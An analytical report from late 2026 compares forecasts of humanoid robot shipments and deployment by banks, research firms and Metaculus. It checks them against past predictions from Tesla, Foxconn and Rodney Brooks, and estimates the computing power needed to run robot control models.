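In an early report, *Humanoid Robots: Sooner Than You Might Think*, Goldman Sachs estimated that a $6 billion market for humanoid robots within 10 to 15 years could fill 4% of the projected shortage of American manufacturing workers by 2030 and 2% of the world's demand for elderly care by 2035. If every obstacle of design, cost and public acceptance disappeared, the bank thought the market could reach $154 billion, about 26 times as much.

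Bank of America's forecast of 3 billion humanoids by 2060 is the most ambitious of the widely cited forecasts. That would be about one robot for every three people alive then, and roughly seven to ten times the current manufacturing workforce, depending on the estimate. Factories can account for only a small part of that total, so most of the robots would have to work in homes and services, where robots are least proven.

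Activant Capital forecasts a $153 billion market for robots of all kinds in 2030, assuming that the world economy grows by 3% a year, automation accounts for 12% of capital spending, and robots account for 15% of automation spending. Its optimistic case is $259 billion. The 12% and 15% shares don't come from an observed trend in humanoids, so the forecast reflects a belief about how fast the technology will improve.

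### Orders, capacity and share prices

Analysts can also forecast from the bottom up by adding together what individual companies have ordered or plan to make. This works best over a year or two, because suppliers receive orders for gears and motors months before the robots ship. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China in June 2026 partly because of reports from suppliers, according to NDTV.

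Planned capacity is less informative. In February, UBS listed the yearly capacity that Tesla, UBTECH and Boston Dynamics were planning, according to From the Trenches World Report's *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors*. Tesla accounts for 96% of the combined capacity, so a forecast based on the total would mostly reflect Tesla's plans. UBS predicted demand for only 30,000 robots in 2026, a number the industry had passed by September.

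Order books are also an imperfect guide to industrial adoption. Agility's orders all come from one customer and are conditional. HK01's *沙利文2026全球人形機械人報告* (2026) reports more than 13,361 orders for UBTECH's U1, but the U1 is a lifelike consumer humanoid, so these orders are evidence of demand from households rather than factories.

Government targets can help forecasters or mislead them. Two Chinese ministries want humanoids in regular use at a range of workplaces by the end of 2026, with the ability to deploy them by the ten thousand, according to 聯合新聞網's *大摩再度上調大陸人形機器人出貨預期 全年估達5萬台*. State-owned companies can buy robots to meet such a target whether or not the robots save money. South Korea's government wants the country to produce 1,000 humanoids a year by 2029, while Goldman Sachs thinks Korean supply chains could support about 74,000 in 2030. That gap is very large, even allowing for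 the parts those supply chains sell abroad.

Company valuations also imply forecasts of robot adoption. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion. Activant calculates that if Figure went public in 2028 or 2029 at 15 times its yearly revenue, it would need about $2.6 billion in revenue to justify that valuation. That would take about 215,000 robots in continuous paid use at $1,000 a month each. At the $8,500 a month that Agility charges for Digit 5, Figure would need only about 25,000 robots, which is still 25 times the number of Figure 03 robots built by November.

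### Experts and forecasting platforms

Goldman interviewed a robotics engineer in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI robotics may need 10 million hours of interaction data*. The resulting report compares robots' current ability to handle objects with the state of driverless cars either before 2015 or around 2017 and 2018, and forecasts progress two to four times faster. Driverless cars took another 8 to 11 years to reach their current state. At the faster pace, robots would need roughly two to six years to become as reliable as driverless cars are now, which puts that point between 2029 and 2032.

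The report also estimates that general-purpose robots need 10 million hours of high-quality data, ten times the largest collection reported so far. These estimates are useful because they come from someone who does the work, but they rest on one interview rather than a survey, and handling objects may not improve in the same way as driving.

Forecasting platforms collect predictions from many people. When Epoch AI published the study by Denain and Rivière, it also released a series of robotics questions with one such platform, Metaculus. The profile of exmateriae, a forecaster who writes questions for the site, showed these estimates in early December 2026:

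| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When general-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |
| Chance that someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 80% | 31 |
| Chinese share of the world's high-precision reducer shipments at the end of 2030 | 67% | 11 |
| Robotics companies that reach a value of $100 billion before 2032 | 4.5 | 15 |

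On a separate Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 19 forecasters gave an estimate of August 2030. They expect fast progress, since robots currently struggle to connect cables inside a computer case. They also expect heavy spending. A $500 billion project would cost about 18 times Goldman's forecast for humanoid sales in 2030, which is about $27 billion. Both forecasts could be right if a government or a very rich company builds well ahead of demand.

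None of these questions gives a figure for total humanoid sales. An older one, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), asks about robots sold for housework before 2031, and 23 forecasters put the total at 3.5 million. When an earlier copy of the question closed on Metaculus in November 2024, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 1.6 million to 11.3 million.

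Forecasts can also shift quickly. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By mid-2026, they put the chance at 74% (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*).

The main weakness of these prediction markets is that few people trade in them. Mantic's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* shows odds from a set of linked markets that gave an 88% chance of at least 5,000 humanoids and a 91% chance of at least 10,000. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any year with at least 10,000 humanoids also has at least 5,000, and with more traders someone would have corrected the error.

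### Current forecasts compared

Banks seldom publish their full models, so the table lists the kind of evidence each forecaster cited. Among research companies, the Swedish firm Berg Insight forecasts furthest ahead. Its forecast appears in AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026), and Counterpoint's latest full-year figure appears in The Standard.

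| Issuer and date | What it counts | Forecast | Method or evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | world shipments | 75,000 in 2026; 890,000 in 2030; 6.5 million in 2035 | better AI models, makers' plans, falling costs | El Cronista |
| Bank of America, March 2026 | world shipments | 90,000 in 2026; 1.2 million in 2030 | growth with falling parts costs | Fortune |
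| Deutsche Bank, June 2026 | world shipments | nearly 50,000 in 2026; 700,000 in 2030; 7 million in 2050 | prices and makers' expansion plans | Wallstreetcn |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | China, sales to outside customers only | 50,000 in 2026; 446,000 in 2030 | supplier reports, trials, state policy | NDTV |
| UBS, September 2026 | humanoids | five-year forecasts raised; no take-off before 2030 | comparison with electric cars | Sina |
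| Counterpoint, August 2026 | world shipments | over 50,000 in 2026 | shipment tracking | The Standard |
| Berg Insight, September 2026 | world shipments | 26 million in 2040 | not stated | AZoRobotics |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | world production | 75 million in 2031 | trend extrapolation, which its authors distrust | Denain and Rivière |
| Metaculus, 2025 | home robots, total sold before 2031 | 3.5 million | 23 forecasters | Metaculus |

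Goldman's figure of 6.5 million robots must be sales for 2035 alone rather than a running total, because multiplying it by the bank's average price gives $139 billion, almost exactly the market value the bank forecasts for that year.

Most of these forecasters have a commercial interest in the sector. In its report, Goldman recommended buying shares in Nvidia, Amazon and Walmart, and the bank runs a basket of Asian humanoid stocks. In an earlier humanoid forecast, it warned readers that it might have a conflict of interest (Goldman Sachs, 2024). When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China, it also raised its target price for Leaderdrive, a maker of robot gears, from 269 to 464 yuan (聯合新聞網). Counterpoint and Berg Insight sell market research, much of it to companies that benefit from interest in the sector, and Activant invests in start-ups.

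Forecasters with a commercial interest don't always benefit from a high number. Banks earn money whether clients buy or sell, and UBS recommended selling some humanoid stocks in the same report that raised its forecasts. Epoch AI and Metaculus have less at stake financially, but that alone doesn't make their figures more reliable. Epoch AI's extrapolation is the highest number in the table, and Epoch AI has less confidence in it than the other forecasters have in theirs.

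### Differences of definition and differences of belief

Estimates of current humanoid sales differ mostly because they define humanoids differently. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 sold in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint counted 22,000. UBTECH alone sold 16,123, but only 921 of them were full-size, according to HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首*. Counterpoint credited UBTECH with only about 1,000. Without UBTECH's 15,202 smaller robots, Frost & Sullivan's total would be about 21,000, so those robots account for nearly the whole gap. The Chinese industry alliance that claimed over 30,000 shipments also includes UBTECH's smaller robots in its ranking, which probably explains why its figure was so high.

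Definitions explain less of the gap between forecasts for 2030. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 446,000 robots is lower than Bank of America's 1.2 million partly because it covers only China and leaves out robots that companies build for themselves. If China still accounted for about 80% of the market, Morgan Stanley's figure would imply roughly 560,000 robots worldwide, less than half of Bank of America's forecast. Including robots built for internal use could close some of the remaining gap, since Tesla and Hyundai plan to put large numbers in their own factories. The rest must reflect different expectations about demand.

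Much of the difference between the four banks' forecasts for 2030 comes from their different starting figures. Price doesn't explain it, since Morgan Stanley's forecasts imply an average of about $34,000 per robot that year and Goldman's imply about $31,000. All four banks also expect similar growth until 2030, with sales doubling every 13 to 15 months, which means they expect growth to slow almost immediately to about half its present pace.

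Two of those starting points for 2026, Goldman's 75,000 humanoids and Bank of America's 90,000, already look too high. Counterpoint estimates that the industry shipped 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. It would have to ship another 37,000 in the last quarter to reach Goldman's figure and 52,000 to reach Bank of America's, which is over three times the third quarter's total. The forecasts could still be right if they define humanoids more broadly than Counterpoint does, but Goldman's figure for 2025 is 14,668, lower than Counterpoint's, which suggests that Goldman's definition is not broader. If shipments start from 55,000 in 2026 and grow at the forecast rates, they would reach Goldman's later figures about six months late and Bank of America's about nine months late.

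Goldman and Deutsche Bank disagree about what robots will be able to do after 2030. Their sales forecasts for 2030 are only about 25% apart. Goldman then expects sales to double every 21 months, reaching 6.5 million in 2035, while Deutsche Bank expects them to double every six years and not reach 7 million until 2050. Deutsche Bank's slower growth would make sense if humanoids filled a limited set of jobs and then improved gradually. For sales to grow as fast as Goldman expects, humanoids would have to keep spreading into new kinds of work. Berg Insight's forecast of 26 million in 2040 is consistent with Goldman's path.

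Forecasts also disagree about which jobs come first. Metaculus forecasts 3.5 million home robots by the end of 2030, nearly twice the number Goldman Sachs's figures imply for all uses. In its previous forecast, Goldman expected almost all of the 250,000 humanoids sold in 2030 to be industrial, and it still expects warehouses and logistics to lead. Factories are the more likely early market for useful work because they are controlled and have trained staff nearby, but households could buy large numbers of cheap robots that do very little.

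Counterpoint has been the most optimistic about industrial use in the short term. In January 2026 it forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would account for 72% of installations in 2027, according to Bug.hr's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and warehousing accounted for about 18%. For the forecast to hold, the share would have to quadruple within about a year, and nothing in the factory trials suggests that it will. By August the firm predicted only that service and industrial uses would overtake entertainment and research within five years, which is much more plausible.

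Another risk Goldman names is that progress in robotics could slow if the developers of powerful AI systems chose to limit their work because of safety concerns, according to *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (2026). The size of the effect would depend on how much robots rely on frontier models, and so far they have relied mainly on their own data.

### From sales to working robots

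To estimate the size of productive fleets from these forecasts, we need to know what share of new robots will do paid, repeated work and how long they will last. Estimates of real-world use earlier in 2026 put the current share at roughly 7% to 15%. AgiBot is at the low end, with just over 1,000 robots, or about 7%, deployed in industry, shops and services when its 15,000th left the factory in June. The share is lower for production work alone. Frost & Sullivan counted 1,200 robots in production work in the first half of the year, about 3% of sales.

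The calculations below use three cases. In the first, the productive share stays at 10%. In the other two, it rises evenly from 10% in 2026 to 30% or 60% in 2030, then stays there. All three cases assume that sales grow smoothly between the years for which each bank gives a figure, and that every robot works for four years.

| Productive fleet at the end of 2030 | Share stays at 10% | Share rises to 30% | Share rises to 60% |
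|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 180,000 | 460,000 | 880,000 |
| Bank of America | 230,000 | 610,000 | 1.2 million |
| Deutsche Bank | 130,000 | 350,000 | 680,000 |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | 90,000 | 240,000 | 460,000 |

The estimate of how much work robots will do in 2030 changes about fivefold depending on the productive share, but less than twofold depending on which of the three worldwide bank forecasts is used. Estimating the share well therefore matters more than choosing between the forecasts.

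The next table shows when the number of robots *entering* productive use in a year first reaches 60,000 (meaningful deployment) and 600,000 (large deployment).

| Forecast | Meaningful: 10% | Meaningful: 30% | Meaningful: 60% | Large: 10% | Large: 30% | Large: 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 | 2035 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Bank of America | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 | after 2030 | after 2030 | 2030 |
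| Deutsche Bank | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 | 2049 | 2040 | 2034 |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | after 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | after 2030 | after 2030 | after 2030 |

The forecast dates for meaningful deployment are close together because sales are growing so fast that even a threefold error shifts the date by less than two years. The dates for large deployment span two decades, mostly because Goldman and Deutsche Bank disagree about the 2030s.

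The middle case seems most reasonable for 2030. It requires the productive share to triple in four years, which is plausible if throughput improves as UBTECH and others expect. A share of 60% would require entertainment and research buyers to become a minority even as their own purchases keep growing. But if only production work counted and its share stayed at 3%, Goldman's forecast wouldn't reach 60,000 robots a year until 2033. Including the wheeled general-purpose robots that the banks leave out would bring the dates forward a little.

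Service life affects fleet size much less before 2030. In the middle case with Goldman's forecast, the fleet would be about 390,000 robots if they lasted only two years and about 470,000 if they lasted eight.

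## How earlier robot forecasts turned out

In early 2026, two banks badly underestimated how many humanoid robots the industry would ship that year. Tesla has repeatedly given dates for when its robots would do useful work that were years too early. The record is too small to show that forecasts generally underestimate shipments and predict useful work too soon, and some of it contradicts that pattern.

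### Tesla's dates for Optimus

Elon Musk announced a humanoid robot in August 2021 and said it could go on sale as early as 2023, though Tesla had no working prototype to show (Fortune, 2022). Morris (2024) reports the targets Musk gave in April and July 2024. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) is the source for most of the later targets.

| Date of statement | Forecast | Outcome |
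|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | on sale as early as 2023 | still not on sale in December 2026 |
| April 2024 | working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | basic tasks only, no deliveries |
| June 2024 | "a thousand to a couple thousand" working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | none in material use |
| July 2024 | "genuinely useful" robots inside Tesla in 2025, "hopefully" high production for others in 2026 | missed |
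| January 2025 | about 10,000 built in 2025, several thousand doing "useful things" by December | hundreds built, none in material use |
| January 2026 | production starts before the end of 2026 | started by October |
| October 2026 | deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | not yet due |

Musk's January 2025 forecast is the most damaging because it described his own company's plans for the next 12 months. Quartz (2025), citing The Information, reports that Tesla's internal goal was to build 5,000 robots that year and that output was still in the hundreds. In January 2026 Musk said Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way".

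Tesla's target date for selling Optimus robots to outside customers has slipped by about four years in the five years since the first announcement. In August 2021 the target was the end of 2023, 28 months away. In October 2026 it was the end of 2027, 14 months away. If the wait keeps shrinking at that rate, the first deliveries will come at the end of 2031. That is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line. But *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the robot's hands, durability and AI all still need work.

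Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, so its robot output could jump in 2027 even if none of them do productive work.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the nearest comparison to general-purpose robots because both are easy to demonstrate but have to cope with rare events. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that industry executives made around 2017. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

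In 2019 Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis operating by 2020, according to Verdict. Tesla started a trial with about a dozen cars in June 2025. Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026) reports that Tesla had just over 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas by December 2026, about a thousandth of the number Musk had promised for 2020. But the fleet had more than tripled in eight weeks, and Tesla's total driverless miles had grown fivefold in nine weeks. A technology that arrives very late can still spread quickly once it works, so a later start date doesn't necessarily mean slower growth afterwards.

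Rare events can raise the cost of supervision because many machines may need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars run by Waymo, the market leader, crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. The cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. Factory robots could have the same problem. One person may be able to look after 20 robots that fail at random times, but not 20 that all fail in the same minute because someone changed the lighting or delivered a bad batch of parts.

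### Foxconn and Japan's personal robots

In 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, said his company would have a million robots within three years. It had about 10,000 at the time, and the whole world used roughly a million industrial robots. Five years later Foxconn had about 40,000 in China. Gou's forecast was more than 20 times too high, even though he was predicting his own company's purchases of a machine that already worked. Phone assembly involves small, flexible parts and new models every year, which probably made fixed robot arms a poor substitute for workers.

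The Japan Robot Association predicted in the mid-2000s that the worldwide market for personal robots would exceed $50 billion a year by 2025. Japanese companies already had impressive prototypes. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Rodney Brooks, recounts that Honda unveiled its walking humanoid ASIMO in 2000 and that Sony developed a small humanoid called QRIO in 2003 but never sold it. The home robot that did sell was the vacuum cleaner. Brooks's former company, iRobot, has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but at a few hundred dollars each, their combined price is less than the $50 billion predicted for a single year.

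### Forecasts of 2026 shipments

If shipments in the fourth quarter of 2026 are similar to those in the third, the industry will ship about 55,000 humanoids this year. About 43,000 of those would go to Chinese customers, and about 52,000 would come from Chinese makers. Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only China, so the table uses a range of 43,000 to 52,000 for them.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast for 2026 | Likely result | Forecast ÷ result |
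|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, January | 14,000 (China) | 43,000 to 52,000 | 0.3 |
| Morgan Stanley, first revision | 28,000 (China) | 43,000 to 52,000 | 0.6 |
| UBS, February | 30,000 | 55,000 | 0.5 |
| Bank of America, March | 90,000 | 55,000 | 1.6 |
| Morgan Stanley, June | 50,000 (China) | 43,000 to 52,000 | 1.1 |
| Deutsche Bank, June | nearly 50,000 | 55,000 | 0.9 |
| Goldman Sachs, September | 75,000 | 55,000 | 1.4 |

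Morgan Stanley's first forecast, of 14,000 robots, was very cautious. The bank put China's 2025 sales at about 12,000, according to tech360.tv (2026), so it was predicting growth of only 17% in an industry whose output had been doubling every six months. It first raised the forecast because of the final 2025 numbers and current progress. In June it raised the forecast again, saying that robots were moving from stage demonstrations to factories, shops and restaurants, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). That explanation is only partly right, because entertainment, research and data collection still accounted for about 60% of shipments in the first half of the year.

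The increases changed Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 much more than the growth it expected from then to 2030. After the first increase, it forecast 262,000 robots for 2030, or 9.4 times the 2026 figure. Its June forecast of 446,000 is 8.9 times the new 2026 figure. The bank's forecast of the market's dollar value changed much more than its forecast of robot numbers. It once expected China's humanoid market to reach $1.64 billion by 2030, according to Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list*. It now expects about $2 billion this year and $15 billion in 2030, according to NDTV.

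Besides its central forecast, UBS gave an optimistic case of 35,000 robots and a "blue-sky" case of 40,000, according to From the Trenches World Report (2026). Shipments had reached 38,000 by the end of September, so they almost certainly passed 40,000 in October. But UBS also predicted that, however many robots were built, only a small proportion would be able to do simple tasks autonomously outside entertainment and robot training. That prediction has held up well, since the share of new robots doing paid, repeated work is still around 10%.

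Goldman Sachs has raised its long-term estimate even more. It first expected a $6 billion humanoid market within 10 to 15 years, then $38 billion by 2035, a figure repeated in Robots In Life's *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years*. Its current estimate for 2035 is about $138 billion. Nobody will know which figure was closest until 2035.

### Brooks's predictions

Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He judges that they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he gave final scores to the last ones dated before 2030. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and none would routinely carry parcels from a van into a house. He scored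 both predictions as correct 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either ability. His prediction that dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030 is still open.

This is a better record than most, but Brooks's method makes it look stronger than it is. He mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is wrong only if it happens sooner. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers freely choose pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area, before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like this eight years early, but by a strict definition he doesn't count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars. Remote help matters for costs, but he was too pessimistic by the ordinary meaning of his prediction.

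In January 2026 Brooks also wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel, and might never do so. Eleven months later, Cybercabs with no steering wheel or pedals are on the road in Texas. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Tesla staff still move stuck ones remotely.

Brooks's main argument about humanoids is that companies train them on videos and recorded movements, which contain little or no information about force. He accepts that learning from data transformed speech recognition, but points out that engineers first processed the sound with methods developed for telephone networks, which keep the parts of the signal that a listener needs. Robotics has no comparable way to record and process touch. He therefore predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

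The 2026 results count against the strongest version of this argument, since cameras can evidently teach robots more fine manipulation than Brooks expected. A Physical Intelligence robot turned a key relying only on cameras, which surprised Benjie Holson, who designed the Robot Olympics. Holson works with Brooks, who had used Holson's challenges as examples of what humanoids couldn't do. In *Motus2*, video of people helped a robot hand with tasks such as screwing in a light bulb.

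Brooks's view of the hands themselves is better supported. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. A year later, Musk called the hand the main design problem, because fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear. Brooks's forecast for 2036 will be hard to score, since "pathetic" can't be measured and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome too.

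### How long useful robots took to spread

Humanoids have already had one modest success in factories. Between 2012 and 2018, Brooks's earlier company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had human-like upper bodies but no legs. One Sawyer worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and ran for 35,236 hours. But Rethink closed in 2018 and no boom followed, so the 4,000 to 8,000 humanoids doing productive work today don't prove that one has begun.

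Industrial arms are the best long-run comparison because factories buy them for their output. The first started work at General Motors in 1961, and about 5 million were in service in 2025. That growth takes about 22 doublings, so the number in service doubled every 35 months on average. Growth has slowed over time, and yearly output now doubles about every 98 months.

Brooks gives a faster-growing example, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Total launches grew about 38% a year, which he considers very high for complex hardware. The table applies these rates to humanoids, assuming that 6,000 enter productive use in 2026.

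| Growth rate | Doubling time | Meaningful deployment (60,000 a year) | Large deployment (600,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms, recent | 98 months | 2053 | 2080 |
| Industrial arms, average since 1961 | 35 months | 2036 | 2045 |
| Falcon 9 launches | 26 months | 2033 | 2040 |
| Banks' humanoid sales forecasts to 2030 | 14 months | 2030 | 2034 |

The recent rate for arms is a poor guide because it comes from a mature industry. The two middle rows are more useful, and suggest that if humanoids spread like earlier successful hardware, meaningful deployment would come in the mid-2030s, several years later than the bank forecasts imply.

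In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people mistake the speed of research and publicity for the speed of deployment, which is much slower. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that adoption was getting faster, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. But humanoid makers have advantages that the first makers of robot arms lacked, including existing suppliers of motors and batteries, and software that can improve every robot already sold. Growth seems most likely to fall between the historical rates and the banks' forecasts.

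### Whether the pattern holds

Of the seven forecasts for 2026, four were below the likely result and three above it, and the median was only about 10% too low. Only Morgan Stanley's first two forecasts and UBS's were clearly too low. Both banks failed to foresee the same surge in early 2026, so the three forecasts are little more than one piece of evidence that shipment forecasts tend to be too low. Goldman's forecast was too high even though the bank published it in September, and Tesla's and Foxconn's forecasts of their own robot numbers were far too high.

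Most of the evidence that forecasts predict useful work too early comes from Musk. He had reasons for optimism that an independent analyst would not, because investors value Tesla partly on his plans for Optimus. UBS, which had less at stake, was right that few robots would do useful work in 2026, and Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had promised. Who makes a forecast may therefore matter more than whether it concerns shipments or useful work. Famous failures are also easier to find than targets that companies met without much publicity, so the record looks worse than it is.

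This evidence justifies only modest adjustments. Forecasts of next year's shipments should keep their central figure but use a wider range, from roughly half to twice that figure. The date a manufacturer gives for its robots doing useful work is best treated as the earliest plausible date, and Tesla's record justifies adding at least two years to the dates it gives.

Historical growth rates are a reason to move the middle estimate for meaningful deployment from 2028 or 2029 to about 2030, and to take a date in the mid-2030s seriously. If robots are slow to start doing useful work, that would eventually hold back shipments too. Labs and entertainers can buy 50,000 robots a year, but they are unlikely to buy most of the 700,000 to 1.2 million that banks expect in 2030.

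## The computing power needed to run one robot

Published systems vary widely in how much data-centre computing each robot uses. Some humanoids use none to control their movements, while one research model needed two of Nvidia's most powerful chips for a single robot. Most of the difference comes from the type of model, how quickly the robot has to react, and whether robots share a chip.

### One control cycle

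Suppose a humanoid has to put a box on a shelf. Its cameras take a picture, and a large model, called the planning layer, uses the picture and the instruction to select the robot's next step. A much smaller and faster model, called the action layer, turns that step and the latest sensor readings into a target position for each joint. Motor controllers drive the joints towards those positions, and the cycle repeats with a new picture.

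In Figure's *Helix*, the planning layer has 7 billion parameters and updates seven to nine times a second. The action layer has 80 million parameters and updates 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that adds a third network, with 10 million parameters, to handle balance and contact. This network sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Helix runs entirely on chips inside the robot.

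A network delay that barely affects planning would ruin the fastest control. With a 10-millisecond round trip to a server, a planner that updates every 125 milliseconds would deliver each new goal slightly late, and the robot would keep working towards the old one in the meantime. Figure trained Helix's planning and action layers with a time lag between them, so the action layer learned to work from a slightly old goal. But the action layer itself updates every 5 milliseconds, so the same delay would put it two updates behind, and the balance network would fall ten behind. Wireless delays also vary, and a single long one could come just as the robot slips.

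Some robots can run even the action model on a server, because it produces many movements at once. Only the controller that carries out those movements has to be onboard. *π0.7* (2026) describes a VLA with 5 billion parameters that generates a "chunk" of 50 movement steps, or one second of motion. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them while the server prepares the next chunk. Physical Intelligence trained the model with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the robot would move smoothly despite them.

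Long action chunks make a robot react late. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) had ten robot arms sort toy bricks, all controlled by one shared chip. Old chunks hurt performance much more when the arms had to pick moving bricks off a turntable than when the bricks lay still. A robot that stacks boxes can therefore share a server with more robots than one that works at a moving conveyor.

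### How much work each type of model does

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, a third of what training takes. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, for a two-armed robot with three cameras. The model encodes the camera images with 0.4 billion parameters, processes about 800 tokens of images and text with 2 billion, and refines 50 movement steps ten times with 0.3 billion. That adds up to about 4 trillion operations per request.

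A robot using π0 makes about two requests a second (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*). It therefore needs an average of about 8 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of an H100's peak.

World action models need far more computation because they generate video as well as robot movements. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known one, Nvidia's DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters. DreamZero refines the video and the movements together in steps, and each step takes two passes through the model, one with the instruction and one without.

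| | π0 (VLA) | DreamZero (WAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.7 billion | 14 billion |
| Tokens per request | about 850 | thousands |
| Operations per request | about 4 trillion | about 170 trillion, assuming 3,000 tokens and one refinement step |
| What limits speed on a data-centre chip | arithmetic for images and text, memory bandwidth for movements | arithmetic |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read the model's parameters from its memory. It limits the last stage of a VLA because the chip has to read all the parameters again for each refinement, but does little arithmetic with them.

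DreamZero at first took 5.7 seconds per chunk on one chip, much too slow to control a robot. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven updates a second, on two of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They ran the two passes on separate chips, reused results that barely changed between steps, and switched most of the arithmetic to 4-bit numbers. They also retrained the model to work with one refinement step instead of four, which alone cut the time from 0.35 to 0.15 seconds.

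A developer might accept DreamZero's much larger computing load because the model copes better with unfamiliar situations. In new places with new objects, a two-armed robot running DreamZero made 62% of the possible progress on tasks from its training, compared with 27% for the best VLA that Ye and colleagues tested. On tasks outside its training, the scores were 40% and 16%. Nvidia, which developed DreamZero, sells the chips that such models need, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

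WAMs are also starting to need less computing power. *EWAM* (2026) reports a model that generates 16 movements in 0.26 seconds on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with about a fifth of an H100's peak speed. Generating the movements takes about 12% of the time they cover, so in principle eight robots could take turns on one card. *Flex-π* (2026) describes a WAM that can skip the video and refine only 32 movement tokens instead of all 806 tokens. Ye and colleagues found that skipping the video saved little time in DreamZero, so the benefit depends on the model's design.

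Adding image generation to a VLA can also greatly increase the computing power it needs. Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on one H100, where each request takes 38 to 127 milliseconds. With a new request every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the chip is busy between 8% and 42% of the time. An optional 14-billion-parameter model generates images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which helps π0.7 follow instructions. This model uses four more H100s for 1.25 seconds, usually about every four seconds. That averages 1.25 H100s per robot, several times what π0.7 itself uses.

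### What fits inside the robot

The leading robot computer is Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which draws 40 to 130 watts. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists its peak speed as 258 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a quarter that of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Its memory bandwidth is about a twelfth of the H100's. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), a study for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the Thor's computing power at roughly a fourteenth that of the B300, one of Nvidia's largest data-centre chips.

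Power and cooling rule out a much larger chip. A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, and the robot draws a few hundred watts in normal motion. At 400 watts, including 130 for a Thor, it runs for five hours. Replacing the Thor with a 30-watt board that only handles cameras and communication would extend that to almost seven. A B300-class chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. On Chiam and colleagues' figures, the chip alone would drain the battery in about an hour and a half, not in minutes as they say. That is still too short for useful work, and the robot couldn't carry the cooling equipment.

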